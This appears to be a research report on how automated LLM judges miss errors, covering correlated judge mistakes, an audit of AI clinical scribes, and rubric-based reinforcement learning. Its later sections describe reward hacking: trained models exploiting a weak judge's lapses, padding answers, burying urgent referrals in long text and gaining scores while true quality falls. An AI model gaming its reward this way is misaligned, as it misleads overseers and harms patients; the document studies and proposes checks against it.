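A second judge will not expose a gap that it shares with the first. Suppose the 1,000 notes go to another judge with the same detection rates, whose mistakes on individual notes are otherwise independent. Neither judge can detect omissions, but they agree with each other on about 90% of the notes (kappa 0.56), while each agrees with the expert on only 81% (kappa 0.40). The second judge can therefore seem to confirm the first, even though both miss the same errors.

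Real automated judges also repeat each other's individual mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested this, mostly in September 2026, on 5,003 verdicts from seven human-labeled collections. They used Jev, a classifier that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text, and three inexpensive LLM judges: GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

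Although Jev works very differently from the LLM judges, they gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time when Jev was confident and wrong. If their errors were independent, they would have matched 50.3% of the time. More expensive models from the same three companies repeated the errors too. When the researchers passed Jev's least certain verdicts to an LLM judge, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 percentage points.

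An "error" in this study is any difference from the human label, and when every judge contradicts a label, the label may be wrong. On most of the collections with graded scores, Jev and the LLM judges also gave lower scores than the human raters did. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may have followed an unstated convention about how generously to score. Such a convention would still be human knowledge that all the judges lacked. Most of the material was essays and chat replies rather than professional work, but the pattern fits Feng and colleagues' earlier finding that combining three judges didn't bring the rankings closer to the physicians'.

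### An audit of three commercial products

When a product is in use, there is usually no answer key. In *One note in three* (2026), Fox, Markham and colleagues, who also tested judges on omissions in clinical notes, audited three commercial AI scribes. They put 142 recorded or scripted consultations through the products and collected 565 notes. Claude Opus 5 searched the notes in twelve different ways and proposed 13,678 errors, of which 5,898 passed a filter for importance. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each remaining error, with a third to settle ties, and 618 survived.

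At least one of these errors appeared in 31.3% of the notes, or 24.8% excluding invented identities and dates, which a patient's record would normally supply. The largest group of errors concerned allergies and medication. Two of the products also described physical examinations in notes of telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said an examination was impossible, but the note described an examination of the patient's rash.

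Two clinicians, one of them an author of the study, checked samples of these errors without knowing the panel's verdicts and upheld 32 of 33. That author also reviewed nine candidates that the models had rated important but rejected, and judged all nine to be real failures. The panel was therefore strict, and the true error rate may well be higher.

The judge's strictness depended almost entirely on one instruction. When told to refute anything refutable, it confirmed 9.3% of a sample of 1,295 candidate errors. With a lenient instruction and the same model and settings, it confirmed 79.0%. The share of sampled notes judged to contain an error ranged from 28% to 97%, depending on the standard. A company that reports an error rate without the judge's instructions therefore tells a buyer very little. If it rewords the instructions between two versions of its product, it may mistake the effect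 for a change in quality.

The audit may have missed some omissions. They made up 23.1% of the confirmed errors, compared with 54 to 86% in the human audits mentioned earlier. Language models searched for the errors and may have overlooked omissions, as they did in the planted-error experiment. The panel also rejected some omissions because the missing fact appeared elsewhere in the note. However, the audit found an omission in 15.4% of notes, which is close to the 18% reported in another study by physicians who reviewed their own AI-drafted notes.

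### From the benchmark to real notes

Fox and colleagues then ran the judges from the planted-error experiment on 261 of these notes, 87 with a confirmed omission and 174 with no confirmed error. None of the thresholds from the benchmark carried over, so a developer who had copied one would have got the wrong error rates. With a new threshold, the prompt that lists facts first still caught more omissions than the best of the eight ordinary judges, with half as many false alarms.

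The benchmark's clean notes were probably part of the reason. They matched the researchers' lists of facts, but a scribe leaves out many minor facts, so a judge is likely to score even an acceptable real note lower.

A developer needs labelled notes from the product itself to set a new threshold. Those labels may also be incomplete, since some of the 174 notes without a confirmed error may have had omissions that the strict panel rejected or the models never proposed.

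### What a model learns from an incomplete judge

Developers also use judges' scores to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the higher-scoring ones. This takes far more scores than experts could provide. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small training run in which a judge scored about 12,800 answers for roughly $12. At ten minutes per answer, an expert would need more than 2,000 hours to score them.

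If two answers differ only in a quality that doesn't affect the score, training doesn't favour either one. If that quality conflicts with something the judge rewards, training reduces it. Suppose each fact in a clinical note has a 1 in 400 chance of being wrong. A note with 40 facts then has a 9.5% chance of containing a false statement, and the judge from the invented case flags it about 13% of the time. If the model leaves out half of the facts, the judge flags the note only about 9% of the time, so training on this judge would favour notes that leave facts out.

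Rubrics tend to have the opposite effect, because most criteria reward an answer for containing something. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Three even stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results.

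With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes. Of the criteria for which the model had just begun to earn credit, all three stronger models rejected 39% early in the medical training and 65% by the end. Often GPT-4o mini had accepted an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the share of rejected criteria stayed between 15% and 21%.

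The better judge didn't make up for what the rubrics left out. The three strong models compared answers from the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B with answers from the untrained model. When they used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of the medical questions. Without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to what an answer should contain, and less than 9% to whether its content was correct or unwanted.

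*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) puts more of the blame on the way developers add up the criteria. The usual reward is

R = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i, and sᵢ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. With equal weights, a reminder to drink enough earns as much as the right decision about whether someone needs emergency care, and it is much easier to produce.

The researchers measured this incentive by editing an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

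They then trained Qwen3-4B on such rewards. Its score on HealthBench's question-specific rubrics rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on a separate set of physician-written criteria for judging whether the answer gets the decision right for the particular user. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which is that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in a long text.

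To remedy this, the researchers grouped the criteria so that an answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in that group. Suppose a group contains the emergency decision, which the model gets right 20% of the time, and the reminder to drink. Adding the reminder to every answer would earn half of the points if the two criteria were scored separately with equal weights, but only 20% on average if they were scored as a group.

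Grouping the same criteria, without rewording them, recovered a third of the loss. A version that also cancelled a group's points for serious faults, such as delaying urgent care, reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model. How the criteria are added up therefore explains part of the loss. Much of it remained, so Mahmoud and colleagues are probably also right about missing criteria.

Neither team had clinicians read the trained models' answers, so the evidence that quality fell comes from other language models. The result also depends on the subject, since for writing and dialogue, judges without a rubric mostly preferred the second team's rubric-trained model.

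### When experts rated the trained model

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans. An unchanged copy of Qwen3-30B graded the plans using rubrics that another language model had drawn up from published papers. Afterwards, 25 machine learning experts compared the trained and untrained models' plans for 100 research goals. Three experts assessed the plans for each goal, and the work took 225 hours.

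Training on an automated judge improved the model's plans. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time, and the average score they gave rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. But the trained model won only 43.7% of comparisons on clarity and 36.4% on feasibility, which covered unnecessary steps and complexity.

The grader did not detect this loss. Its scores for the plans' efficiency in cost and effort rose during training, while those from Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, fell. The researchers had limited the length of the plans, so longer text alone doesn't explain the added complexity. They also used Claude's scores to decide when to stop training, and the losses might have been larger if they had continued.

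In *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, Xia, Xu and Shi (2026) report a similar pattern, in which a model's scores on some parts of a rubric steadily fall during training while its total score rises. A developer can see such a loss by plotting the score for each part separately, but only if the rubric covers the quality being lost.

Adding the missing quality to the reward can help. *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards* (2025) describes a note-writing model whose reward covered unsupported claims and missing ones. GPT-5 found fewer omissions in the model's notes after training and preferred them for brevity. In *ClinAlign* (2026), rubrics checked by doctors made a model's advice about urgent care more consistent and left fewer vague criteria for it to exploit. Rubrics that the researchers generated from general principles did as well or slightly better on the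 same 7,034 questions, so doctors may not have to check every rubric.

The evidence for these gains comes mainly from automated scores. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) reports that gains from expert-derived rubrics survived when two judges from other model families scored the answers without a rubric. The model is therefore unlikely to have merely learned the quirks of one judge, but the gains could still reflect errors that all the judges share.

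### What it costs to find the gap

Planting errors is the most direct test. In the invented case, a developer could delete an important fact from each of 50 sound notes and show the judge both versions. The judge would flag two or three notes in each group, which would show that it was not detecting the missing facts. Preparing the notes takes most of the effort but little expert time. In the planted-error experiment on clinical notes, a physician checked 70 items from six stages of the work in a single sitting. The main limitation is that researchers can only plant faults they have thought of.

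Measuring agreement separately for each criterion takes almost no extra work if the experts have already recorded what was wrong with each output. In a random sample of 100 notes from the invented case, about 15 would contain only an omission, and the judge would flag perhaps one of them. Rare faults need a different approach. If a hazard occurs in one note in a hundred, the sample will contain about one example, so the developer would have to plant more examples.

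Comparing reasons takes more work, because experts have to write theirs down and someone has to match them with the judge's. The comparison is easier when the judge names a specific fault. Among the commercial scribes' notes with a confirmed omission, the procedure that checks facts one by one identified the same missing fact as the audit in three quarters of the notes it flagged. The other quarter would also count as successes if only agreement were measured, though the procedure may have found a different real omission in those notes.

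During training, developers can also compare the judge's scores with those of a stronger judge. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes doing this every 20 steps with a judge from another model family. If the training judge's scores keep rising while the stronger judge's fall, the model is exploiting the training judge. This check is inexpensive and detected such exploitation on research plans, but it won't reveal a fault that both judges miss or that the rubric doesn't cover.

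Only regular samples of expert labels can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, and they are the most expensive check. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* reports that human evaluators took ten minutes on average to assess a clinical summary, while the automated judge took 22 seconds. Human evaluators would therefore need about 17 hours to assess 100 summaries. An oncologist can cost up to $500 an hour, according to *Metric Match* by Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026), and at that rate the 100 assessments would cost more than $8,000. They would cost about $900 at the Rwandan study's rate of $9.17 per clinician evaluation.

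Unell and colleagues developed a method that requires fewer expert labels. They have several language models score all the outputs, draw 20 random subsets, and send experts the subset on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement with them across all outputs. This reduced the number of labels needed by 32.5% and saved up to $1,041.67 on one medical dataset. But the method estimates only overall agreement, which can hide a skill the judge lacks.

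It also matters which outputs the experts see. Many monitoring systems would send them the ones the judge flagged. In the invented case, the experts would find that 72% of the flagged notes were faulty and might be satisfied with the judge, while about 142 notes with omissions passed unseen. A random sample of 50 notes that the judge had passed would contain about eight of these omissions. Clinicians might notice only half of them, as they did in the small study of medical summaries, but finding four in a day's reading would be enough to show that something was wrong.
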